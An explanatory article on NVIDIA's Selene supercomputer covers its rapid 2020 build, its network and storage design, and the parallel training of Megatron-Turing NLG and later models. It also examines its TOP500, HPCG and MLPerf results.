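# NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer: how it was built, what it trained, and what followed it

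## What was Selene, and how was it built in under four weeks?

Selene is a supercomputer that NVIDIA built for its own researchers in the spring of 2020. It began with 280 identical servers holding a total of 2,240 NVIDIA A100 chips, and NVIDIA doubled its size later that year. It entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers at number 7. Researchers later used it to train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a language model with 530 billion parameters. According to Caulfield's December 2020 post on NVIDIA's blog, *Role of the New Machine*, Selene is in a co-location site, a building that houses computers for a fee, one block from NVIDIA's California campus.

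NVIDIA wanted its own supercomputer partly because its researchers needed a large shared machine and because the company could learn from building one how to improve the servers it sells. Julie Bernauer, who led the team that installed Selene, gave these reasons in a podcast that Finkle summarizes in *Mooning Over Selene*. In June 2020, the technology news site SiliconANGLE suggested that Selene could also serve as a showcase to help sell those servers. Most of the detail about the machine comes from NVIDIA staff, though other records confirm some of the basic numbers.

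A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many arithmetic operations at once, and a node is one server in a cluster. Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. With 64 bits it keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. With 16 bits it keeps only two or three, but this is often enough for training neural networks and much faster. A petaflop/s is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and an exaflop/s is a thousand times that. Speeds are comparable only at the same precision. TOP500's *Selene* entry lists a theoretical peak of 79 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic for the enlarged Selene. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) puts its peak in 16-bit arithmetic at about 1.4 exaflop/s, nearly 18 times as high with the same chips.

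The last term is all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers from many GPUs and gives each GPU the total. When GPUs train copies of one model on different data, each GPU computes its own corrections to the model, and all of them need the sum of those corrections before the next training step. A slow all-reduce leaves GPUs idle at every step, so much of Selene's network design is meant to speed it up.

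### Inside one server

Selene is built from DGX A100 servers, which NVIDIA also sells. Mike Houston, the company's chief architect for AI systems, presented the server's specification at the Hot Chips conference in August 2020. His *DGX A100 SuperPOD* describes a server with eight A100 GPUs, each with 40 GB of memory, and two 64-core AMD processors. The AMD processors run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs, which do nearly all the arithmetic. Each server weighs 123 kg and draws at most 6.5 kW.

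Cutress (2020) reported in *AMD Scores First Top 10 Zen Supercomputer… at NVIDIA* that each server launched at $199,000. He put the total for Selene's servers at about $28 million, but that assumes 140 servers. The list price for 280 is about $56 million, before switches, storage and cables. NVIDIA presumably paid far less, since The Next Platform, a trade publication, estimated that the company had paid less than half the list price for an earlier in-house machine.

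Inside the server, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast chip-to-chip connection. Six switch chips join all eight GPUs, so any GPU can reach any other at full speed, which is 300 GB/s in each direction for each GPU, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026).

Traffic to other servers takes a slower route, InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Each DGX A100 has eight InfiniBand ports for computing, one for each GPU, and each port carries 200 gigabits a second. There are eight bits in a byte, so that is 25 GB/s in each direction. A GPU can therefore send data to a neighbor in its own server 12 times as fast as to a GPU elsewhere. (NVIDIA usually quotes NVLink at 600 GB/s, which adds the two directions together. Setting that figure against 25 GB/s would double the apparent gap.)

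Even so, eight ports were a lot for one server. The previous generation generally had one 100-gigabit port for every two GPUs (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA DGX A100 SuperPod Detailed Look*), so the bandwidth per GPU had quadrupled. In a later lecture, *"Big Iron" AI Systems*, Houston (2022) explained the number of network cards as an attempt to get closer to NVLink's performance.

### Joining the servers together

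NVIDIA builds its clusters from blocks of 20 servers, which it calls scalable units. Each block has 20 servers because each switch has 40 ports, so 20 can connect to servers and 20 to the rest of the network, with equal bandwidth in both directions. A scalable unit has eight of these "leaf" switches. The first port of every server connects to the first leaf switch, the second port to the second switch, and so on.

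Seven scalable units make a full DGX SuperPOD of 140 servers. *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD* (Tierney, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) describes a design with 80 "spine" switches above the 56 leaf switches, and 28 "core" switches above those. Each level has roughly 1,120 cables, one for every GPU. Engineers call this layout a fat-tree because it keeps its full width all the way up instead of thinning out towards the top.

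Matching the ports helps during an all-reduce, when NVIDIA's communication software has the first GPU in one server exchange data with the first GPU in the others, the second with the second, and so on. Within a SuperPOD, this traffic doesn't need to go above the spine switches. The core switches carry data only when it moves between differently numbered ports or to another SuperPOD.

In June 2020 NVIDIA gave the capacity of Selene's whole network as 56 TB/s. This matches the combined rate of all its ports sending at once, since 280 servers had eight ports each, and each of those 2,240 ports could send 25 GB/s. A single GPU could get at most 25 GB/s by this route, unless it also used another GPU's port.

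GPUs normally carry out an all-reduce themselves, passing partial sums over the network. With a feature called SHARP, Selene's InfiniBand switches add up the numbers as they pass through and send back the total, which reduces traffic and frees the GPUs for other work. Houston's slides show a gain from SHARP on 128 of Selene's servers (1,024 GPUs) for messages of 8 to 256 megabytes, the range labeled as best suited to deep learning. The test measured only the all-reduce. A full training run would gain less because it spends only part of its time communicating.

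### Storage and job software

Each server reads its data through separate InfiniBand ports on a separate network, so that loading files does not hold up an all-reduce. Training usually reads the same dataset many times over, and Selene's storage takes advantage of this by keeping copies close to the GPUs. Houston listed four tiers for the 280-server machine:

| Tier | Capacity | Combined speed |
|---|---|---|
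| Server memory used as a file cache | 0.5 PB | 112 TB/s |
| Flash drives inside the servers | 8.4 PB | 14 TB/s |
| Shared file system (Lustre) | 5 PB | 1 TB/s |
| Object storage for bulk data | over 100 PB | 0.1 TB/s |

Each tier is roughly ten times slower than the one above it. A dataset that fits in the servers' own memory or drives needs to cross the storage network only once. High-resolution video and uncompressed images often do not fit, so the shared file system also had to be fast.

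Users submit jobs to Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler that decides when each job runs and on which nodes. A job normally comes as a container, which packages a program with all the libraries it needs. Enroot, an NVIDIA tool, unpacks the container into an isolated area without needing administrator rights, and a plug-in called Pyxis lets Slurm launch it across many servers at once. NVIDIA also connected Selene to GitLab, a system for managing code, so that an engineer could start tests that used tens of thousands of GPU-hours with one click.

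### Building it in spring 2020

NVIDIA had built clusters for its own use before Selene. NVIDIA's *The Making of DGX SATURNV* describes one with 124 servers and 992 GPUs. Circe followed with 36 servers, and by June 2019 the company had expanded it to 96 servers with 1,536 GPUs. The expanded machine used two large switches with 648 ports each, and NVIDIA wrote at the time that this design could support no more than 108 servers. Growing such a cluster requires buying the large switches long before there are servers to fill them.

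Selene's small switches removed that problem by letting technicians install a block of 20 servers, switch it on and test it before starting the next. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia built its Selene supercomputer for coronavirus research in just 3 weeks* (2020), which draws on an NVIDIA blog post, attributes the 20-server block to Circe. That is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's 2019 description, and the block seems more likely to be a lesson the engineers took from Circe than a part of it.

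The blocks were identical and needed the same cables, so NVIDIA worked out the lengths in advance and had the cables bundled with Velcro before they reached the site. Technicians then only had to lay each bundle in place and plug in the ends. This saved a lot of time, because a 140-server SuperPOD uses about 15 km of optical cable.

The pandemic limited how many people could be in the building. Technicians worked in pairs, in four-hour shifts, according to ServeTheHome's *0 to Supercomputer NVIDIA Selene Deployment*. NVIDIA changed the packaging so that a mechanical lift could take each server straight from its box to the rack. Houston's slides list a planned pace of 20 servers per shift for two engineers and a record of 60 servers in one day across two shifts. At the planned pace, two shifts would install only 40, so either more than one pair worked that day or the pair beat the plan. Mayersen,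 in *Nvidia assembled the world's 7th fastest supercomputer in one month*, puts the whole team at six people. On the record day, the team could install servers only as fast as the loading dock could take them in.

Once a server was in its rack, software checked its connections, installed the operating system and stress-tested the hardware. Administrators working from home validated the cabling of each 20-server block. On average, a server ran its first user job four hours after it was racked.

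For visual checks, staff remotely drove Trip, a two-wheeled robot with a camera, along the aisles to look at status lights and loose cables. Its name came from a worry that people on site would trip over it. ServeTheHome found the robot a little odd, since one would expect a system of this size to report its status lights over the network. Selene also sent automatic alerts about faulty hardware to a Slack channel, and the robot was probably more a convenience than a reason for the fast build.

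Published build times range from three weeks to three months, partly because they count different things. On May 14, 2020, NVIDIA announced that it had deployed a SuperPOD in three weeks, but that cluster had 140 servers, half as many as Selene had when it entered the TOP500 list. In June, with all 280 in place, NVIDIA said the build had taken less than four weeks, which is consistent with Mayersen's figure of three and a half weeks. By August, Houston's slides gave three weeks for the 280-server machine and less than ten days for each SuperPOD. Two SuperPODs built one after the other at that rate would take just under three weeks, so the three-week figure may count only the days of installation. Some secondary accounts give three months, which matches none of NVIDIA's statements and may be a slip for three weeks.

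"Under four weeks" is the safest figure because it is the earliest NVIDIA gave for the full 280 servers. It appears to cover the work on site, from unpacking to a running machine. It leaves out the months of design, the manufacture of the servers and the preparation of the cables. NVIDIA made the GPUs and had just bought Mellanox, which made the network equipment, so it did not have to wait in line for parts as a customer would.

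### From 280 servers to 560

By November 2020, Selene had grown from two SuperPODs to four. The TOP500 records, which do not depend on NVIDIA's blog, also show a doubling, from 277,760 processor cores in June to 555,520 after the expansion.

| | June 2020 | After the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 280 | 560 |
| GPUs | 2,240 | 4,480 |
| InfiniBand switches | 494 | 850 |
| Flash storage | 7 PB | 14 PB |
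| Combined speed of compute ports | 56 TB/s | 112 TB/s |

The last figure for the larger machine comes from the same multiplication as before. Houston also mentioned 60 km of InfiniBand cable in the 2022 lecture, four times the 15 km that NVIDIA reported for its first SuperPOD.

Selene's GPUs also changed. The August 2020 specification lists 320 GB of GPU memory per server, or 40 GB for each A100. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, from January 2022, describes all 560 servers as having 80 GB GPUs. NVIDIA must have made the switch between those dates, but it is unclear whether it replaced chips or whole servers. The extra memory mattered for language models because a model of a given size could fit on half as many GPUs.

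### Who used it

More than 450 people at NVIDIA were actively using Selene by December 2020. Houston's job included sorting through their proposals, and Caulfield reports that Houston tried to balance research, advanced development and production work. Many projects could share the machine because Slurm can allocate a few servers or a few hundred. Mayersen wrote in 2020 that Selene was handling about a thousand tasks. Bryan Catanzaro, who led a team of more than 40 researchers working largely on language models, said they could not do their jobs without Selene and still wanted more computing power.

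Other groups worked on self-driving cars, graphics rendering, genomics and quantum chemistry. Bernauer said Selene's main goal was to support NVIDIA's researchers. It also ran coronavirus research, such as simulations of how molecules bind to proteins. Some early headlines presented this as Selene's purpose, but Mayersen describes it as a use for spare capacity.

One well-documented example is *FourCastNet* (Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), a neural network that forecasts weather and was trained on global records from 1979 to 2017. It takes in 20 variables, such as wind and temperature, on a grid with squares about 25 km wide, and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast. The team, mostly from NVIDIA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, trained the network on Selene and two public supercomputers with the same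 type of GPU, Perlmutter in California and JUWELS Booster in Germany.

On 1,024 of Selene's GPUs, less than a quarter of the machine, training reached 91.8 petaflop/s. JUWELS Booster reached 99.1 petaflop/s on three times as many GPUs. Larger runs lose efficiency on any machine, so the comparison favors Selene, but the team also found that the best approach differed between the two machines. On Selene, running more copies of the model improved performance more than splitting each copy among several GPUs. Kurth and colleagues attributed this to Selene's balance between bandwidth inside and outside the server, which reduced the overhead of very large all-reduces. The number of ports can't fully explain the difference, since JUWELS Booster also had one 200-gigabit port per GPU, in a network with a different layout.

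Once trained, the model produced 100 versions of a 24-hour forecast in 12.4 seconds on one Selene server. Forecasters run many versions from slightly different starting points to see how uncertain a prediction is. According to the paper, the same task takes a conventional physics-based model 984,000 node-seconds (one node-second is one server working for one second), about 80,000 times as many. However, the conventional model used a finer 18 km grid, which requires more computation, and the comparison excludes the computing time needed to train the network.

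## How did Selene train language models too large for one server?

Training a language model adjusts numbers called parameters, and it needs memory for much more than the parameters themselves. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* counts 20 bytes per parameter. The parameter itself takes six, because the software keeps a 2-byte version for fast arithmetic and a 4-byte version for accuracy. Its gradient, the correction computed at each training step, takes another six for the same reason. The other eight hold two running averages used by Adam, a common training algorithm. A model with 530 billion parameters needs 10.6 TB. A Selene server with 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the model would need 17 servers before it processed any text.

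Training also produces activations, the intermediate results that each layer of the network passes to the next. The software runs text forward through the layers to make a prediction, then works backward to compute the gradients, and it needs the activations in both passes. Activation recomputation saves memory by keeping only the activations at the boundaries between layers and computing the rest again during the backward pass. A full batch of 1,920 text sequences would still need 16.9 TB, so the software splits the batch into microbatches. The stored activations for a microbatch of one sequence take 8.8 GB.

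Training time is the other obstacle. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, would take 288 years on a single V100, the GPU that preceded the A100.

Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for dividing a large model among GPUs, is older than Selene. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100 GPUs in 32 DGX-2H servers. They split each copy of the model among eight GPUs and ran 64 copies. The system reached 15.1 petaflop/s, or 76% of what 512 GPUs would manage if each worked as fast as one GPU alone. The team noted that a model with more than 16 billion parameters would need more memory than the 16 GPUs in one server had. On Selene, researchers got past that limit by combining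 three ways of dividing the work.

### Tensor parallelism

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has two blocks. In the attention block, each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on earlier tokens. The second block has two large matrix multiplications. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices in both blocks among several GPUs.

The second block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple nonlinear function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies that by a second matrix B. With two GPUs, Megatron gives each GPU half the columns of A. Each GPU can then compute half the columns of XA in full and apply GeLU to them immediately. If A were split by rows, each GPU would have only a partial sum for each number in XA. The GPUs would have to add these sums together before applying GeLU, because applying it to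 the partial sums first would give a different result.

Megatron splits B by rows, so each GPU can multiply its half of the result by its half of B without communicating. A single all-reduce then adds the two products. The attention block is easier to split because its many "heads" are independent and can run on different GPUs. It also ends in one all-reduce, so each layer needs two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

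These all-reduces occur in every layer for every microbatch, and the GPUs must wait for the result, so tensor parallelism is suited to the fast NVLink connections inside a server. According to Narayanan and colleagues' formula, a GPU that shares three layers of the 530-billion-parameter model with seven others sends about 1.8 GB for each sequence of 2,048 tokens. At full speed, that takes about 6 milliseconds over NVLink and 70 over InfiniBand. Splitting a layer among more GPUs also gives each one smaller matrices, which GPUs multiply less efficiently.

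### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers, called stages, on different servers. The first server runs its layers and sends the output to the second, which runs the next group, and so on. The servers exchange data only at the boundaries between stages, where the output for the same model and sequence is about 84 MB. InfiniBand can carry that in a few milliseconds.

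If the whole batch moved through the pipeline as one piece, only one server would be working at any moment. Microbatches solve most of this problem, since the first server can start on the second microbatch while the second server works on the first. But servers at the end of the pipeline still wait for work at the start of each batch, and the pipeline has to empty before the software updates the parameters, so that every microbatch in a batch uses the same ones. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. With p stages and m microbatches, each stage does m units of work and waits for p-1, so the bubble is

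(p-1)/m

of the time spent computing. Four stages and eight microbatches give 3/8, or 38%. More microbatches shrink the bubble, but they require a larger batch, and too large a batch can harm the quality of the model.

Narayanan and colleagues reduced the bubble by giving each stage several smaller groups of layers instead of one large group. A server that would have held layers 1 to 4, for example, holds layers 1, 2, 9 and 10. With v groups per server, the pipeline fills and empties v times as fast, and the bubble falls to

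(p-1)/(vm).

This interleaved schedule raised throughput by up to 10%, but each microbatch passes through the servers v times, so the traffic between them grows by a factor of v.

A technique called scatter/gather reduces the traffic between servers. After the last all-reduce in a stage, all eight GPUs in a server hold the same output. If each one sent it to its counterpart in the next server, the same data would cross the network eight times. Instead, each GPU sends a different eighth through its own InfiniBand port, and the receiving GPUs put the pieces together over NVLink. This improved throughput by up to 11% when the pipeline had a lot of data to send.

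### Data parallelism

Once a group of servers holds a full copy of the model, data parallelism adds more copies, each with its own share of the batch. The copies all-reduce their gradients once per batch instead of several times per layer, so this exchange can run between distant servers. Each GPU exchanges gradients only with the GPUs that hold the same part of the model in other copies. NVIDIA laid out Selene's network for this kind of traffic.

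The batch size limits the number of copies of the model, since each copy needs at least one sequence. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with a batch of 1,536 sequences, so data parallelism alone could have used no more than 1,536 GPUs.

The total number of GPUs is the product of the tensor, pipeline and data parallel sizes, and a poor choice of sizes can halve the throughput. Narayanan and colleagues tested different combinations on a 162-billion-parameter model using 64 GPUs, and the fastest had a tensor parallel size of eight, the number of GPUs in one server. They recommend using tensor parallelism across all the GPUs in a server, then adding pipeline stages until the model fits in memory, and using any remaining GPUs for more copies of the model.

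### The trillion-parameter test

The same team, from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft Research, tested this method on Selene with models of ten sizes. An A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 312 teraflop/s, or 312 trillion operations a second.

| Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Tensor size | Pipeline size | Teraflop/s per GPU | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 137 | 44% |
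| 18.4 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 135 | 43% |
| 145.6 | 1,536 | 8 | 8 | 148 | 47% |
| 529.6 | 2,520 | 8 | 35 | 163 | 52% |
| 1,008 | 3,072 | 8 | 64 | 163 | 52% |

The largest run used 384 of Selene's 560 servers and reached 502 petaflop/s in total. Speed per GPU does not usually rise as a system grows, but here it did because the models grew too, and larger models have larger matrices. When the team kept the model at 175 billion parameters and the batch size at 1,536, speed per GPU fell from 153 teraflop/s on 384 GPUs to 141 teraflop/s on 1,536 GPUs.

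The trillion-parameter result comes from timing training iterations. The team then estimated the length of a full run as

8TP/(nX),

where T is the number of training tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of GPUs and X the speed of each. The 8 is the number of operations per parameter for each token: two in the forward pass, four in the backward pass and two more to recompute the activations. With 450 billion tokens, this gives 84 days. The estimate leaves no time for hardware failures or restarts. A saved copy of the model in training took up 13.8 TB, and Selene could write it at 273 GB/s, so each save would take about 50 seconds.

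The team also compared its method with ZeRO-3, a Microsoft technique that extends data parallelism. ZeRO-3 divides the parameters, gradients and Adam's averages among the GPUs, and each GPU fetches the parameters it needs just before using them. On 384 GPUs, Megatron trained the 175-billion-parameter model at 153 teraflop/s per GPU and ZeRO-3 at 144. On 768 GPUs, Megatron reached 149 and ZeRO-3 reached 88. Narayanan and colleagues attributed the gap to ZeRO-3's heavier traffic between servers, but cautioned that they had run ZeRO-3 without tensor parallelism, which might have helped. The batch size also stayed fixed, so each GPU under ZeRO-3 had half as much work between exchanges on 768 GPUs as on 384.

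### Megatron-Turing NLG

Microsoft and NVIDIA used this approach to train a complete model, Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (MT-NLG). They took tensor parallelism from Megatron, and pipeline and data parallelism from DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library. They divided the model's 105 layers into 35 pipeline stages, one per server, and each server split its three layers among its eight GPUs. One copy of the model therefore occupied 280 GPUs.

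Each batch had 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 3.9 million tokens. The developers trained on 270 billion tokens, which takes about 68,700 iterations. They also published iteration times for several numbers of servers. The bubble and training time in this table are calculated from these figures, assuming one sequence per microbatch.

| | 280 servers | 420 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 8 | 12 |
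| Microbatches per copy | 240 | 160 |
| Bubble, (p-1)/m | 14% | 21% |
| Seconds per iteration (measured) | 60.1 | 44.4 |
| Teraflop/s per GPU (measured) | 126 | 113 |
| Days for 270 billion tokens | 48 | 35 |

The real run must have taken somewhat longer, because the developers started with batches of only 32 sequences and increased them over the first 12 billion tokens. Small batches leave most of a 35-stage pipeline idle. This phase covered less than 5% of the tokens, so it probably added only a day or so, though interruptions could have added more.

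Training on 420 servers instead of 280 saves almost two weeks but uses about 11% more GPU time. The larger bubble alone would have reduced the speed from 126 to about 119 teraflop/s per GPU, but the measured speed was 113. The rest of the slowdown probably comes from work that happens once per iteration, such as the all-reduce of the gradients, because it takes up a larger share of a shorter iteration.

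All of these speeds include recomputed work. One in four operations repeats the forward pass to save memory, so only about three quarters advance the training. Narayanan and colleagues say they count this way, and applying their formula to MT-NLG's iteration times reproduces both 126 and 113 teraflop/s per GPU. Useful throughput on 420 servers was therefore about 85 teraflop/s per GPU, or 27% of the peak.

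MT-NLG also ran more slowly than earlier tests suggested it could. It reached 126 teraflop/s per GPU on 2,240 of Selene's GPUs, whereas Narayanan's team had measured 159 for a model of the same shape on the same number of GPUs. The hardware was the same and the batch sizes were similar, so the difference is probably in the software, perhaps in DeepSpeed's pipeline, which lacked Megatron's interleaved schedule. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) lists MT-NLG at 36% of peak, the trillion-parameter test at 52%, and MegaScale, a later system, at 55% on 12,288 A100 GPUs. Such comparisons are rough because research groups differ in whether they count recomputed work.

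MT-NLG beat GPT-3, which has a third as many parameters, on most of the tests MT-NLG's developers reported. When each prompt included a few solved examples, it scored 87.2% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, against 86.4% for GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 82.4% against 79.3%. The gap was larger on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, at 84.8% against 77.5%. The two models were also trained on different data, so size may not account for all of the improvement. The developers found strong biases in MT-NLG's output, especially about ethnicity, and advised against deploying it without countermeasures.

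### Too large for its data

Two months after the MT-NLG paper, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the largest language models were too big for the amount of computation used to train them. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. They concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. OpenAI researchers had earlier recommended growing the model much faster than the data, and most large models of the time had been trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

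By this analysis, a model with 520 billion parameters should be trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as MT-NLG was. That would also take about 40 times the computation, which was not realistic on Selene. The practical alternative was a smaller model. Extending the DeepMind estimates to the amount of computation used for MT-NLG gives roughly 80 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

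The team tested its idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about two thirds of the computation used for MT-NLG. The scores below are for prompts without solved examples.

| Test | MT-NLG (530 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 82.0% | 81.8% |
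| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| BoolQ | 78.2% | 83.7% |

Chinchilla scored higher on all of these tests except PIQA, though some margins are under one point. It also scored far higher on RACE-h, a reading test, but Hoffmann and colleagues say that result is not comparable because the teams used different prompts. The two models were trained on different text, which could explain some of the differences. Still, matching MT-NLG with less than a seventh of the parameters is strong evidence for the objection, and the smaller model also needs much less computation to run.

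Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best result only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Many developers now go further and train small models on far more data, because small models cost less to run after training. MT-NLG had only about half a token per parameter, but the way Selene divided the model works just as well with more data.

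### Megatron in 2026

NVIDIA still develops the software, now as a library called Megatron Core. The models have changed more than the basic method. MT-NLG used every parameter for every token, but many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A model can then have many more parameters without more arithmetic per token.

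This upsets the balance that suited MT-NLG. Every expert still takes up memory, but its matrices are so small that tensor parallelism would cut them into pieces that GPUs process inefficiently. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes two additions to the original methods. Expert parallelism puts whole experts on different GPUs and sends the tokens to them. Context parallelism divides a long text among GPUs. The software can also divide the attention blocks one way and the experts another on the same GPUs. The slower network between servers remains a problem. Without optimization, sending tokens to experts and back can take up to 60% of training time.

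NVIDIA used Megatron Core to train its Nemotron 3 models, and the contributors listed in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) include Narayanan, Shoeybi and Patwary from the earlier Megatron papers. The largest model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), is close to MT-NLG in size, with 550 billion parameters, but uses only 55 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens, 74 times as many as MT-NLG. By the usual estimate of six operations per token for each parameter used, its training took about eight times as much computation. Most of the matrix arithmetic used 4-bit numbers, compared with 16-bit numbers for MT-NLG. In a later phase that taught the model to handle long texts, NVIDIA used 8-way tensor, 32-way context and 128-way expert parallelism, with only two pipeline stages.

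The run went wrong twice. After about 8 trillion tokens, the model's errors began to rise because engineers had switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers for adding up some gradients while trying to speed up the all-reduce between copies. They went back to an earlier saved version of the model and restored the 32-bit sums. The errors rose again at around 16 trillion tokens, and the team never found the cause. They went back to the version saved at 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate (the size of each correction) early, and ended the training at 20 trillion.

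NVIDIA has also built smaller models in the family. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one that has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on a corpus of 25 trillion tokens. To make its successor, NVIDIA trained that model on another trillion tokens to imitate Ultra's predictions, then trained it further on programming and other tasks. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the successor scores 51.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, higher than Ultra's score.

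## What did Selene's TOP500 and MLPerf results measure?

Selene's public rankings come from two tests. The TOP500 list ranks computers by their performance on HPL, a program that solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a neural network to a set accuracy. NVIDIA ran both tests itself, but outside organizations set the rules and publish the results.

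### HPL and the TOP500

HPL solves a system of n linear equations in n unknowns by eliminating one unknown after another, which takes about (2/3)n³ operations. Dividing that number by the running time gives the speed. Owners choose n, usually the largest value for which the n × n coefficients fit in memory, because a bigger problem keeps the processors busier.

For Selene's second entry, TOP500 lists n, the number of equations, as 6,598,656. Solving them takes 1.9 × 10^20 operations, or about 50 minutes at the speed Selene reached. The coefficients take up 348 TB, almost twice what 4,480 GPUs with 40 GB each could hold. Selene therefore probably had its 80 GB GPUs by November 2020, unless the program kept some of the coefficients in the servers' main memory.

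| | June 2020 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 280 | 560 |
| HPL speed (petaflop/s) | 27.58 | 63.46 |
| 64-bit peak (petaflop/s) | 34.57 | 79.22 |
| HPL speed as share of peak | 80% | 80% |
| Power (kW) | 1,344 | 2,646 |
| Gigaflop/s per watt | 20.5 | 24.0 |
| TOP500 place | 7 | 5 |

In its second TOP500 entry, Selene had twice as many servers and was 2.3 times as fast. Its listed peak speed rose by the same factor, so the peak per server was about 15% higher than in the first entry. Higher GPU clock speeds could explain this increase.

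Every later list through June 2026 repeats Selene's November 2020 result, so it has dropped only because other machines passed it. It placed sixth in both 2021 lists, ninth in June 2023, 13th that November, 30th in June 2025 and 35th in November 2025. By June 2026 it was 45th, according to TOP500 (2026), and the new leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, was 35 times as fast. TOP500 called the turnover in the November 2026 list a historic low, so Selene has probably not fallen much further.

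The list also gives Selene 555,520 "cores", most of which are blocks of arithmetic circuits inside the GPUs. The 560 servers each have two 64-core AMD processors, for a total of 71,680 processor cores. The other 483,840 are the GPU blocks, 108 on each A100. A block on one company's chip can do far more work than a core on another's, so core counts are a poor measure of speed. But they are useful for checking the machine's size. The same calculation for 280 servers gives 277,760, which matches the June 2020 entry.

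### Other peaks for the same machine

NVIDIA preferred to advertise Selene's peak AI performance, a much larger number than its HPL result. In December 2020, Caulfield called peak AI performance "a more important metric" than HPL and put Selene's at 2,795 petaflop/s. According to a footnote, this figure is for 16-bit arithmetic "with structural sparsity enabled."

Structural sparsity means two of every four neighboring values in a matrix are zero. An A100 can skip multiplying by those zeros and finish in half the time. NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles each GPU's peak from 312 to 624 teraflop/s.

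Most training uses dense matrices, so Selene's practical peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 1.4 exaflop/s. The trillion-parameter Megatron test reached 52% of this dense peak, or 26% of the sparse peak.

The sparse peak of the original 280 servers is also 1.4 exaflop/s. In July 2020, NVIDIA's Kharya credited Selene with more than an exaflop of AI performance in *NVIDIA Breaks 16 AI Performance Records in Latest MLPerf Benchmarks*. The machine then had 2,240 GPUs and a dense peak of 0.7 exaflop/s, so the claim holds only with sparsity.

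### Energy efficiency

The Green500 list ranks the same computers by HPL speed per watt. Selene came second in June 2020 with 20.5 gigaflop/s per watt, and its larger version reached 24.0. Caulfield's post about Selene also mentions a DGX SuperPOD that topped the Green500 with 26.2. That figure came from a run of 2.4 petaflop/s and is not Selene's own result. At Selene's speed per server, such a run would take about 21 servers, or roughly one scalable unit.

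Selene is no longer remarkably energy-efficient. In November 2025 it ranked 96th on the Green500, and the leader, a small French system called KAIROS, did three times as much arithmetic per watt.

### A test that depends on memory

HPL spends most of its time multiplying large blocks of numbers, which suits GPUs very well. But in many scientific simulations, the equations link each point only to its neighbors, so nearly all the coefficients are zero, and the computer does little arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory. HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) imitates this kind of work.

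Selene reached 1.62 petaflop/s on HPCG, which the HPCG project lists as 2.0% of the machine's peak, compared with 80% on HPL. Such a low share is normal. Perlmutter, which uses the same type of GPU, reached 1.7%.

In June 2026 Selene ranked 14th on HPCG and 45th on HPL, partly because many owners never submit HPCG results. The choice of test can also reverse the order of two machines. Gefion, a Danish cluster of newer NVIDIA servers, beats Selene on HPL by 66.59 to 63.46 petaflop/s but scores lower on HPCG, at only 0.75 petaflop/s. Judging by its core count, Gefion has about 1,500 GPUs, a third as many as Selene. Each is much faster at arithmetic than one of Selene's, but its memory speed has increased less.

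### What an MLPerf run times

Unlike those two tests, MLPerf Training involves training a neural network. It measures how long a system takes to bring a model to a target quality, which prevents a company from winning with shortcuts that speed up the arithmetic but leave the model less accurate.

In the closed division, where Selene competed, everyone must use the same model and the same optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. The open division allows any method that reaches the target. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, also sorts results by whether customers can get the system:

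- **Available** systems contain only parts that customers can buy or rent in the cloud.
- **Preview** systems must qualify as available by the next round.
- **Research, development or internal** systems contain experimental or in-house hardware or software.

Selene was an internal machine, but it counted as available in MLPerf because NVIDIA sold its parts. MLCommons publishes the code and a description of the hardware behind each result, so outsiders can check what a company ran.

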